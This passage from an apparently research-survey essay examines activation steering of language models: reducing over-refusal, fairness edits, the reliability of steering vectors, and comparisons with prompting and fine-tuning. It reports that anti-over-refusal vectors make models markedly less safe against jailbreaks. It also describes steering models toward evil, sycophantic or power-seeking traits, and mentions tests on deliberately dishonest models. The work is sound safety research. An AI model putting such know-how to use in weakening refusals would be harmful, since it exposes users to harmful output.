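Since steering can also weaken refusals, it is a possible cure for over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined whether the cure can be specific, meaning that it changes only the behaviour it targets. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
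- **Control specificity:** it keeps closely related behaviour that should not change, in this case refusing harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity:** it keeps that related behaviour when the prompts shift, for example when a jailbreak accompanies a harmful request.

The researchers tested five steering methods on four models. Their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, to make the vectors less likely to weaken justified refusals. For the robustness test, they combined each of 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, making 2,500 prompts. The table shows each model's score before steering, then the range of scores across the five methods after steering. The safety scores come from a classifier that rates how harmful the replies are.

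| Model | Harmless lookalikes answered (%) | Safety on plain harmful requests (%) | Safety with jailbreaks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 88–94 | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 88–94 | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 84–100 | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72–81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Steering reduced over-refusal in every model and mostly preserved refusals of plain harmful requests. General abilities also held up, except that one method cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. But every method made every model less safe against jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B's jailbreak safety score fell by 19 to 30 percentage points, which was between a third and just over half of the original score. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have concluded that most of these vectors were safe.

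Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples made little difference to the losses under jailbreaks. One of the five methods also removes part of what its over-refusal direction shares with the direction for justified refusals. This method did better than most on plain requests but still lost 25 points under jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B.

Goyal and Daumé explain the failure by plotting the hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most. A jailbreak moved the state of a harmful request toward the region occupied by harmless requests. The steering vectors push the model to comply with requests in that region, including the disguised one.

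This seems to conflict with the finding of Zou and colleagues that a harmfulness direction still worked under jailbreaks. The models and attacks were different, but both findings could hold even for the same model, because two kinds of prompt that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separable along one of the thousands of directions the plot leaves out. AlphaSteer's success against unfamiliar attacks also suggests that hidden states often retain some sign of harm. If so, vectors against over-refusal fail partly because their training examples could be separated without that sign. Adding jailbreaks to the examples might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks.

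The problem also occurs in tasks other than jailbreak defense and in audio models. The same researchers steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models followed the document more often and still answered well without one, but irrelevant documents misled them more. With irrelevant documents, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to between 21% and 25%. In audio language models, *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that steering against over-refusal could also reduce justified refusals.

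## Steering toward fairness

There are two main kinds of fairness vector. One represents a type of statement, such as a stereotype, and the other represents a group of people, such as women. Which kind a researcher needs depends on what fairness means in the task.

To make a model rely less on stereotypes, a researcher can contrast stereotypical statements with anti-stereotypical ones, such as "Girls are not good at maths" and "Girls are good at maths". The researcher then subtracts the resulting direction.

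To make a model ignore race or gender in a decision, the researcher needs pairs that differ only in the group, such as two copies of a CV with different names. The resulting direction v represents the group itself. Subtracting it doesn't make the model ignore the group, because it shifts both CVs equally. If h₁ and h₂ are their hidden states, then

(h₁ − αv) − (h₂ − αv) = h₁ − h₂

and the gap between them is as large as before. To close it, the edit has to give both CVs the same reading along v.

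A third aim is to have the model decline to state a preference on contested political questions. The natural way to build this vector is to contrast replies that take a side with replies that don't, so it may resemble a refusal vector more than a stereotype direction.

### One vector for race, gender and occupation

Zou and colleagues built a stereotype vector for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their examples came from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements about race, gender, religion and professions. They used only the statements about race, which they considered the best in quality. They then subtracted the vector at the model's middle layers.

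Steering also changed the model's answers about gender and occupation. The model had wrongly taken "she" to refer to a nurse, but it answered correctly when steered. The correction held even under attacks that bypassed the model's safety training.

The researchers then asked the model to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs. Steering cut the share of descriptions that mentioned a woman from 97% to 55%, and the share that mentioned a Black woman from 60% to 13%. GPT-4's descriptions were similarly skewed in a study reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2024), with a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time.

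Zou and colleagues infer that the vector captures a unified representation of bias, and it did affect both race and gender. Before steering, 62% of the women described were Black (60 out of 97). If steering had changed only gender, that proportion would have stayed the same, and about 34% of all descriptions would have mentioned a Black woman, rather than 13%.

But the vector might represent something other than bias, such as a tendency to mention race and gender. The researchers counted mentions, so leaving out the patient's race would lower the figure for Black women just as describing a White woman would. The evidence on occupations is also limited to a few examples. A better test would build a separate vector from each kind of stereotype, then check whether the vectors point in the same direction and whether each one reduces the other biases as much as the one it was built from.

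### Who gets sarcoidosis

Whether 13% is a fair figure depends partly on how common the disease is in each racial group. *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis* cites a US database analysis that found 141.4 cases per 100,000 Black Americans, 49.8 per 100,000 White Americans, 21.7 per 100,000 Hispanic Americans and 18.9 per 100,000 Asian Americans. The rate was highest among Black women, at 178.5 per 100,000.

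Converting these rates into shares of patients requires the size of each group. If the population is 60% White, 19% Hispanic, 13% Black and 6% Asian, and just over half of Black Americans are women, then Black women make up a little over a fifth of US patients. By that estimate, the unsteered model mentioned them nearly three times as often as it should have, and the steered model didn't mention them often enough.

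The steered figure for women, 55%, is more plausible. *Exploring gender and ethnic disparities in sarcoidosis* cites studies that found slightly higher rates among women in the US and Japan, but more male patients in Sweden and Denmark.

If doctors learn from descriptions that mention Black women too rarely, they might be slower to suspect sarcoidosis in the group that has it most often. As Zou and colleagues increased the steering strength, the share of women in the descriptions settled at about 50%. An even split is roughly right for sarcoidosis but would be badly wrong for breast cancer. The vector contains no information about who gets which disease, so someone would have to check the result for each disease.

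### Hiring decisions

The goal is clearer in hiring, because two applicants with the same CV should have the same chance of an interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and gave them real CVs with names that signalled race and gender. In a simple test, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

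The instruction stopped working when the researchers made the task more realistic. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared when they added details from a company's careers page or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a bias emerged, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. In three commercial models, the bias persisted after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from the company description. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Changing the applicant's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

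A vector designed to counter discrimination against Black applicants would have increased these models' bias. Karvonen and Marks instead used an edit that works whichever group the model favours. At every layer and token, they applied the target edit to the race and gender readings, setting the target halfway between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 4 and 2, the edit sets every reading to 3. Projecting the direction out is simpler, but it would set every reading to 0, far from normal for either group. In early tests, projection left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

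The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The directions came from short machine-written scenarios but transferred well to real CVs. They worked even when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, or Emory, a mostly White one. This suggests that the edit affects the model's representation of race and not just its response to names.

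Editing the hidden states lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The experiment covered only Black and White applicants and two genders, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. Equal interview rates also don't show that a model picks good candidates.

### Counterfactual fairness

The hiring test is an example of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction about a person stay the same if that person had belonged to another group. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tried to achieve this with a constant vector. It used TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN isn't a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

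The researchers used two tasks, predicting whether a young child had a urinary tract infection and predicting whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. For each person, they created a second record with a different race. In one version they changed nothing else, and in the other they had a language model also change any entries it identified as affected by race. They computed the steering vector from the difference between the hidden states for the real and altered records.

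Each cell in the table gives the change in the effect of race, then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points, with the vector applied at a strength of 75. The effect of race is the average change in the predicted probability when the altered record replaces the real one.

| Source of the vector | Infection task | Reoffending task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infection data, race changed alone | −15.4 / −5.5 | −8.9 / −4.3 |
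| Reoffending data, race changed alone | −12.5 / −1.0 | +16.5 / −2.5 |
| Infection data, related entries changed too | −2.1 / 0 | −1.8 / −2.0 |
| Reoffending data, related entries changed too | −8.8 / 0 | −4.6 / −0.6 |

Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight cases, and vectors from one task usually helped on the other. In the eighth case, the effect fell slightly up to a steering strength of about 40, then rose. Anderson and colleagues suspect that changing only race in the reoffending data produced unrealistic records, because other entries are correlated with race.

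It is less clear whether the model learned to ignore race. Adding the same vector to both records leaves the gap between their hidden states unchanged at that layer, so any reduction in the effect of race must come from later processing. For example, steering might push predictions toward 0% or 100%, where changing the input barely changes the probability. The layer they steered also accounted for little of the bias. They chose it because disabling it reduced the effect of race the most, but only by 1.6%.

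### Dialect

Fairness sometimes requires a model to respond to a group difference instead of ignoring it. More than 30 million people speak African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. A model continuing a text such as "But I ain't doing no dishes" should be able to stay in that dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in the dialect and their translations into Standard American English. Even after text in African American English, all six assigned a higher probability to a continuation in Standard American English.

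The dialect also affected how the models classified sentiment. To rule out translation errors, the researchers translated each tweet back into African American English and kept only those that still got the same label as the original. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets got a different label in standard English.

The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for 7,000 pairs of texts in the two dialects. The researchers added it at four layers. To choose them, they corrupted the words that marked the dialect and found the layers where restoring the original hidden state did most to bring back the preference for a matching continuation. The table compares steering with fine-tuning small add-on matrices. The first three columns of results give the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model continued African American English in the same dialect.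 The last two give results before and after steering.

| Model | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | Steered | Standard English continued in kind (%) | Same sentiment label in both dialects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 89.1 → 88.7 | 74 → 86 |
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 79.7 → 78.2 | 73 → 77 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 88.6 → 88.4 | 79 → 86 |
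| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 → 72.6 | 55 → 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 82.9 → 83.3 | 80 → 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 → 87.7 | 51 → 65 |

Steering beat fine-tuning in every model and barely affected how the models continued standard English. Three native speakers from the research team also compared continuations of 200 texts without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time.

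Two of the measures are weaker evidence than they appear. The unsteered Gemma 3 matched the dialect 63% of the time in the earlier audit and 43% in the steering test. The two tests used different samples of tweets, but this 20-point gap is larger than the gain from steering. A model could also raise its agreement on sentiment by labeling more tweets neutral in both dialects, so agreement alone doesn't show that its labels improved.

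An operator also shouldn't turn the vector on for every user who writes in African American English, because earlier research cited in the paper found that Black users want to choose when a model uses the dialect.

### Correcting a bias without reversing it

Steering with a constant vector works best when every question has a right answer. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) used multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of social bias. In one, a man with a notebook and a man in a wheelchair visit a lawyer, and the model has to choose who understood the discussion. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. In other questions, the text does identify the person, and the model should choose that person even if the answer fits a stereotype.

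The method runs the model on training questions, collects the ones it gets wrong, and contrasts the correct answer with the answer the model chose, so no one has to write the pairs by hand. Using a separate vector for each kind of bias raised accuracy by about 10 points on average across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 3 points, for religion in Llama 3.1 8B, to 20, for questions combining race and gender in the same model. For physical appearance, they were only 3 to 7 points.

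Since these vectors point toward correct answers, the gains could come from better reading as well as less bias. But the same method brought little or no improvement on science and reasoning questions in two of the three models, so better reading probably isn't the whole explanation. The vectors also helped, though less, when the researchers removed the answer options and had the models reply freely.

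Pushing against a stereotype is less suitable when fairness means an even split. Suppose a user shows a model a picture of a male doctor and a female doctor and asks which person is the doctor. A fair model should choose each of them half the time. If it chooses the stereotypical person 80% of the time for doctors and 50% for accountants, the gaps between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers are 60 points and 0. A vector that lowers both rates by 15 points changes the gaps to 30 and −30, halving the bias for doctors and creating an opposite one for accountants. The gaps now cancel, so the model shows no overall lean toward stereotypes, but their average size is still 30 points.

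Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues found this pattern in models that process images and text (*DSO*, 2026). In Gemma 3 12B, a difference-of-means vector cut the overall lean toward stereotypes from 18.3 to 8.2 points but raised the average gap per occupation from 26.5 to 30.9.

Their alternative, Direct Steering Optimization, learns the edit through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the edit by trial and reward. An answer earns −1 if it follows the pattern that the model currently favours for that occupation, whether stereotypical or not, and +1 otherwise. The reward therefore pushes each occupation toward an even split. The learned edit is

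h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + c)

where a and c are learned vectors, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and λ is the steering strength. Training also penalises large edits and limits how far the model's output probabilities may shift.

This method uses reinforcement learning, so it is training-free only in the narrow sense that the original weights stay fixed. It needed just 600 examples, and the edit can work while affecting less than 0.005% of the model's parameters. The edit multiplies and shifts the output of the layers that rescale hidden states, which has the same effect as changing those layers' own scaling weights and adding an offset. The method differs from fine-tuning mainly in that an operator can adjust λ afterwards.

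### What fairness costs in accuracy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which they must decide which person a pronoun refers to. Clear sentences have one correct answer, while in ambiguous ones a fair model should not favour the stereotypical reading. The researchers report accuracy on clear sentences separately from the rate of "don't know" replies. For the smaller Qwen model at full strength, accuracy was 99.7% and the "don't know" rate was 45.6%, so accuracy must cover only the questions the model answered. The table combines the two figures into the share of all clear sentences that each model got right.

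| Model | Strength λ | Average gap per occupation (points) | Clear sentences answered correctly (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 60.4 | 76 | 64.5 |
| | 0.6 | 21.5 | 70 | 64.5 |
| | 1 | 5.9 | 54 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 53.5 | 87 | 72.7 |
| | 0.4 | 34.1 | 90 | 72.3 |
| | 1 | 6.6 | 82 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 58.5 | 74 | 51.2 |
| | 0.4 | 47.5 | 74 | 50.8 |
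| | 1 | 26.9 | 73 | 49.6 |

At full strength, the smaller Qwen model had almost no bias left, but it got only 54% of the clear sentences right, down from 76%. It became fairer partly by declining to answer, which its MMLU score hardly shows. The larger Qwen model lost much less accuracy. Llama lost almost none but kept nearly half of its bias.

Accuracy can fall steeply at high steering strengths. In the version of Qwen2.5 7B that processes images, a strength of 0.2 cut the average gap from 25.8 to 15.4 points and lowered accuracy on clear pictures by less than 1 point. Full strength cut the gap by another 7 points but lowered accuracy by a further 16. In Gemma 3 12B, full strength cut the gap from 26.5 to 15.0 points without lowering accuracy on clear pictures.

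Strong steering can also reduce accuracy on the bias questions. Cui and Chen found that accuracy usually peaked at a moderate steering strength and then fell. Most of their bias vectors lowered MMLU scores by no more than 3 points, but one for gender identity lowered them by 8.

Steering a model to ignore race can lower its accuracy even if the edit doesn't damage the model. Sarcoidosis rates differ by race, for example, so a model that ignores race will be worse at predicting who has the disease. Someone has to decide whether a task should use race before choosing a steering strength.

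For the damage itself, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an upper limit:

change in average score ≤ σ√(2D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far steering moves the model's output probabilities, and σ depends on how much scores can vary. For accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. But the limit applies only to prompts on which the divergence is that small, and a small divergence on pictures of doctors and nurses doesn't guarantee a small one on an exam.

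## How reliable one vector is, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts. An average can rise even if steering has no effect on some prompts and makes the answers to others worse. This is a problem for operators, because a user who gets a less honest answer doesn't benefit when other users get more honest ones.

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, and on each one its logit for the honest answer is 0.5 lower than its logit for the dishonest one. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Call this difference m, so m = −0.5. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the honest one is 1/(1 + e^−m), or 38%. Adding an honesty vector then has these effects:

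| Number of questions | Change in m | Probability of the honest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | +3 | 38% → 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 38% → 38% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 38% → 12% |

The average change in m is +1.35, and the average probability of an honest answer rises from 38% to 63%. But on three of the ten questions the vector cut this probability by two thirds, and a paper that reported only the averages would leave out these failures.

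### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this spread for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using difference-of-means vectors and multiple-choice questions. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. They call the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

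For several behaviours, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The questions about some behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later, fell into two clusters, so the average described neither well.

The answer format was part of the cause. To balance the examples, the researchers had randomised whether the target answer was A or B, and Yes or No, but the vectors still moved the model more easily toward one letter than the other. The favoured letter changed from behaviour to behaviour. For some behaviours, the answer format explained much of the variation between questions, but for others most of the variation remained unexplained.

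Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and applied them under another that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually stayed easy to steer, but the average effect was weaker, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't normally do.

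### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so the cause is probably the behaviours themselves or the examples used to represent them. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the hidden states that produce the vector.

Braun studied 36 of the behaviours in Llama 2 7B, making each vector from 250 pairs of examples at layer 13 and testing it at strength 1 on 500 other questions. Steering moved m the wrong way on around a third of the test questions, and on 3% to 50% of them for individual behaviours. This counts any fall in m, however small, so it doesn't mean that a third of the model's answers got worse. For the six most steerable behaviours, m fell on 10% to 23% of questions, depending on the wording of the training prompts.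 For the six least steerable, it fell on about half.

One predictor of success is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the pair differences dᵢ and their mean, v. It is 1 when all the differences point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are scattered.

The lengths of the vectors give a rough estimate of directional agreement, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes v short. If every dᵢ had the same length, directional agreement would equal the length of v divided by that length. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as v, which implies an agreement of about 0.5. Even for these behaviours, v is therefore roughly 60 degrees away from the difference in a typical pair. For the least steerable behaviours, the differences were more than four times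 as long as v, which implies an agreement of less than 0.25.

The other predictor is d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues used to choose a layer. If the positive and negative examples overlap along v, adding v may not move a hidden state from one group to the other.

Across the 36 behaviours, both predictors correlated significantly with a larger average effect and with a smaller share of questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way. Vector length may explain some of the first correlation, because Braun added each vector at its natural length, and v is longer, and so has a stronger effect, when the differences agree. But a stronger effect doesn't usually mean a reversed one, so length can't easily explain the second correlation.

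Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is less informative than it seems, because the classifiers had only 1,000 hidden states to separate, each with 4,096 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate the points, whatever their labels.

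*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same experiments, compares seven kinds of training prompt. None produced vectors that clearly steered better than the others. Some kinds included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and some included both. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the rest.

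I think the thesis goes too far in concluding that improved training data cannot solve the problem. All seven kinds of prompt used the same multiple-choice questions. Herbster and colleagues wrote new scenarios and got much better results than an existing honesty-steering tool on the same models. The seven vectors for a behaviour also failed on different questions. The correlations between their effects on individual questions varied in strength, and many were negative for the vector from five worked examples. If the model's representation of the behaviour were the only problem, the failures should have overlapped more.

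All of this comes from one model released in 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive states + total variance of the negative states)

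Unlike d′, this ratio includes the spread in every direction. Suppose v = (2, 0) and both groups have a variance of 1 on each of two axes. The ratio is 4/(2 + 2) = 1. If the variance on the second axis rises to 4 in both groups, the ratio falls to 4/(5 + 5) = 0.4, while d′ stays the same because nothing has changed along v.

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, accounting for about 58% of the variance. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82, and more elaborate measures of the groups' shapes did worse. The overall correlation fell only to 0.74 after the researchers removed differences between datasets, so the ratio can also help someone choose a layer for a given behaviour. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of differences, fell further,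 to 0.56.

To find out what the ratio measures, the researchers created artificial hidden states that mixed a known trait direction with other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means matched the true direction, but was almost unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped. This suggests that steering works when the right direction can be found from the examples. However, nobody knows the true direction for honesty in a real model, so this explanation remains untested there.

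A developer can compute these measures before generating any steered text, and a low value is a good reason to rewrite the examples or try another layer. A high value is less conclusive because the measures predict the average effect on multiple-choice questions. Neither study shows that they can also predict for which inputs the vector will shift the answer the wrong way, or how well the steered model will write.

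### Why one direction may not fit every input

Researchers have proposed several geometric explanations for these failures. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that the best direction depends on where a hidden state starts. If so, vectors computed in different regions should point in different directions, and a method that adapts to the region should work better than a fixed vector.

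The researchers tested the first prediction on willingness to accept correction. They clustered the hidden states that lacked this trait and computed a separate vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the overall vector.

For the second prediction, they built a method that maps each hidden state into a new space whose coordinates include products of the original numbers. The method moves the state in a straight line there and then maps it back. In the original space, the path is curved, and its direction and length depend on the starting point. The table gives some of the results, showing the rise in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, for the choices and the rise in a trait score out of 100 for free text.

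| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, fixed vector | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, fixed vector | Phi-3.5 mini, curved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Rudeness (free text) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour (free text) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

The curved method won seven of the eight trait comparisons on choices, but only three on free text, where it also tied one. The fixed vector's results in Phi are suspicious because it changed the model's choices by less than 3 points but raised its free-text scores by 61 to 90. The settings may have been wrong for the choices. The curved method used 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait, far more than most steering vectors need.

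Raval and colleagues also report a direct measurement of curvature, which I find hard to interpret. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress hidden states and reconstruct them, and compared the shortest distance along the fitted surface with a straight-line distance. They measured the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's compressed coordinates, so a difference in scale alone could make the two distances disagree, even on a flat surface.

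The evidence is stronger for the curved surfaces that Wurgaft and colleagues found for days of the week. If such a surface governs the model's behaviour, distances along it should match the differences between the model's answers. For questions about people's ages, distances along the fitted curve correlated at 0.999 with differences in the output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

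However, the straight and curved paths in these experiments have the same endpoints and differ only in between. The experiments therefore better explain why a partial push can produce strange answers than why a vector backfires on some inputs. Days, months, letters and ages also have a natural order that gives the curve its shape, and honesty has no obvious equivalent.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea that each concept has a direction but emphasises that the directions overlap. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A change of (3, 4) in the hidden state could be 3 units of the first concept plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. You can't tell which from the change alone, and the same steering vector might help in one case and hinder in the other.

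The cylinder in the name has an axis that runs from a prompt's current hidden state to one that expresses the concept. A steering vector has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it. Under the hypothesis, the perpendicular component can help or hinder steering, depending on its angle around the axis, and the helpful angles differ from prompt to prompt.

The researchers tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of prompts. If the change a prompt needs determined how it responds to steering, prompts that need similar changes should start to show the concept at similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

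Gao and colleagues conclude that the outcome for an individual prompt is inherently uncertain, and they doubt that separability reliably predicts steerability. This doubt conflicts with Bhattarai and Alhanai's results less than it appears to, because a measure can predict the average result for a behaviour without predicting the result for any one prompt.

The claim of inherent uncertainty is too strong. A correlation near zero could also come from noisy measurements, and the theorem rules out only predictions based on the needed change and the steering vector. A prompt's hidden state contains other information, which methods such as AlphaSteer already use to decide how strongly to steer. Still, I think overlap between concepts best explains why some inputs move the wrong way. It would also help explain why Braun's seven vectors failed on different questions, since they probably had different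 perpendicular parts.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

An unreliable vector might still be useful if prompting and fine-tuning were worse. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares steering with both on hundreds of concepts. The concepts come from a random sample of features found inside Google's Gemma 2 models, so the benchmark is not specifically about honesty, safety or fairness.

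A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the request. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't score well by filling irrelevant text with the concept.

The table includes the AxBench results that Heyman and Vandeputte reprinted, and their own results for steering methods trained to imitate prompting. The last row is for the method whose steering strength depends on the token.

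| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained steering vector, one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned add-on matrices | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Constant steering trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-dependent steering trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

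The difference of means, which is used to compute most of the vectors in this field, scored less than a third as high as prompting. Token-dependent steering beat prompting in both models because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, although in the smaller model those answers were also noticeably less relevant to the request.

Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar pattern when they steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They adjusted each steering method until its text was as coherent as prompted text, then compared trait scores out of 100. In Llama 3.1 8B, difference-of-means steering scored 30.2, constant steering at all layers 91.3, token-dependent steering at all layers 96.4 and prompting 95.7. In Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 34.8, 83.6, 83.9 and 71.6, in the same order.

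Most of the improvement over the difference of means therefore came from training the edits and applying them at every layer. Varying the strength by token added only a little. The training examples for these traits were replies the model had written under a successful prompt, so using the method this way requires a prompt that already works. This makes steering more a replacement for the prompt than a way to achieve what prompts can't.

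Combining steering with a prompt may be more useful than using either alone. Gemma 2 9B followed instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into three sections, 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone and at most 71.9% of the time with steering alone. Adding token-dependent steering at one layer to the prompt raised compliance to 93.1%. In Phi-3 mini, the same combination raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8%. Coherence fell by no more than about 2 points in these models, but by 6 in Mistral 7B.

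The ranking of methods also changes with the task. Steering beat fine-tuning on TruthfulQA and in continuing text written in African American English, but did much worse in Anthropic's tests on deliberately dishonest models. A developer would have to compare the methods on the behaviour they want to change, and tune each with similar effort.

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering deserves a place beside prompting and fine-tuning, and they rate the methods on eight criteria. They rate difference-based steering as good on reliability, specificity, reversibility, and computing and data needs. They rate the reliability of prompting as mixed, because results change with the prompt's wording and the order of examples.

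Their rating for the reliability of steering is hard to defend, because their own definition of reliability includes similar results on similar inputs, and Tan and colleagues and Braun found that steering lacks this consistency. Steering is easier to reverse than fine-tuning but not than prompting, since an operator can delete a prompt as easily as a vector. A vector's main advantages over a prompt are that an operator can adjust its strength and that a user can't simply tell the model to ignore it, although a long enough prompt may still cancel its effect.

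According to Braun, inconsistent effects and poor transfer to new prompts have held back the use of steering in real applications. Researchers first edited hidden states to study how models work, and Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques also used the method for testing. The other comparisons in this section used downloadable models that the researchers ran themselves, and none describes steering in a public product.

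## Why one direction fails to carry several requirements

Steering vectors that each improve one requirement, such as honesty, safety or fairness, can fail when they are combined into one. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024) computed a vector for each of three requirements in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each vector worked alone, but when they combined the three, the model did worse on every requirement than it had without steering.

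### Three requirements in one vector

The researchers used three tests:

- **False premises.** Each of 209 questions contains a false claim, for example that the sun rises in the west. The model should correct the claim, and GPT-4 judges whether it does.
- **Neutrality.** Each of 120 questions tells the model to pick one of two options, such as capitalism or socialism, and to answer in one word. The model should decline.
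- **Harmless requests.** The model should answer 200 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process.

The first test measures factuality more than honesty. A model that hasn't learned which ocean is the largest will fail to correct a false claim about it, however honest it is.

The other two tests score refusals in opposite ways. In both, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A reply containing one passes the neutrality test but fails the test of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

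The researchers used PCA to find a direction for each of the three requirements. They then tried to make a single vector in two ways, by averaging the three directions and by running PCA once on all the examples pooled together.

| Vector | False premises corrected (%) | Neutral on preferences (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.56 | 10.83 | 67 |
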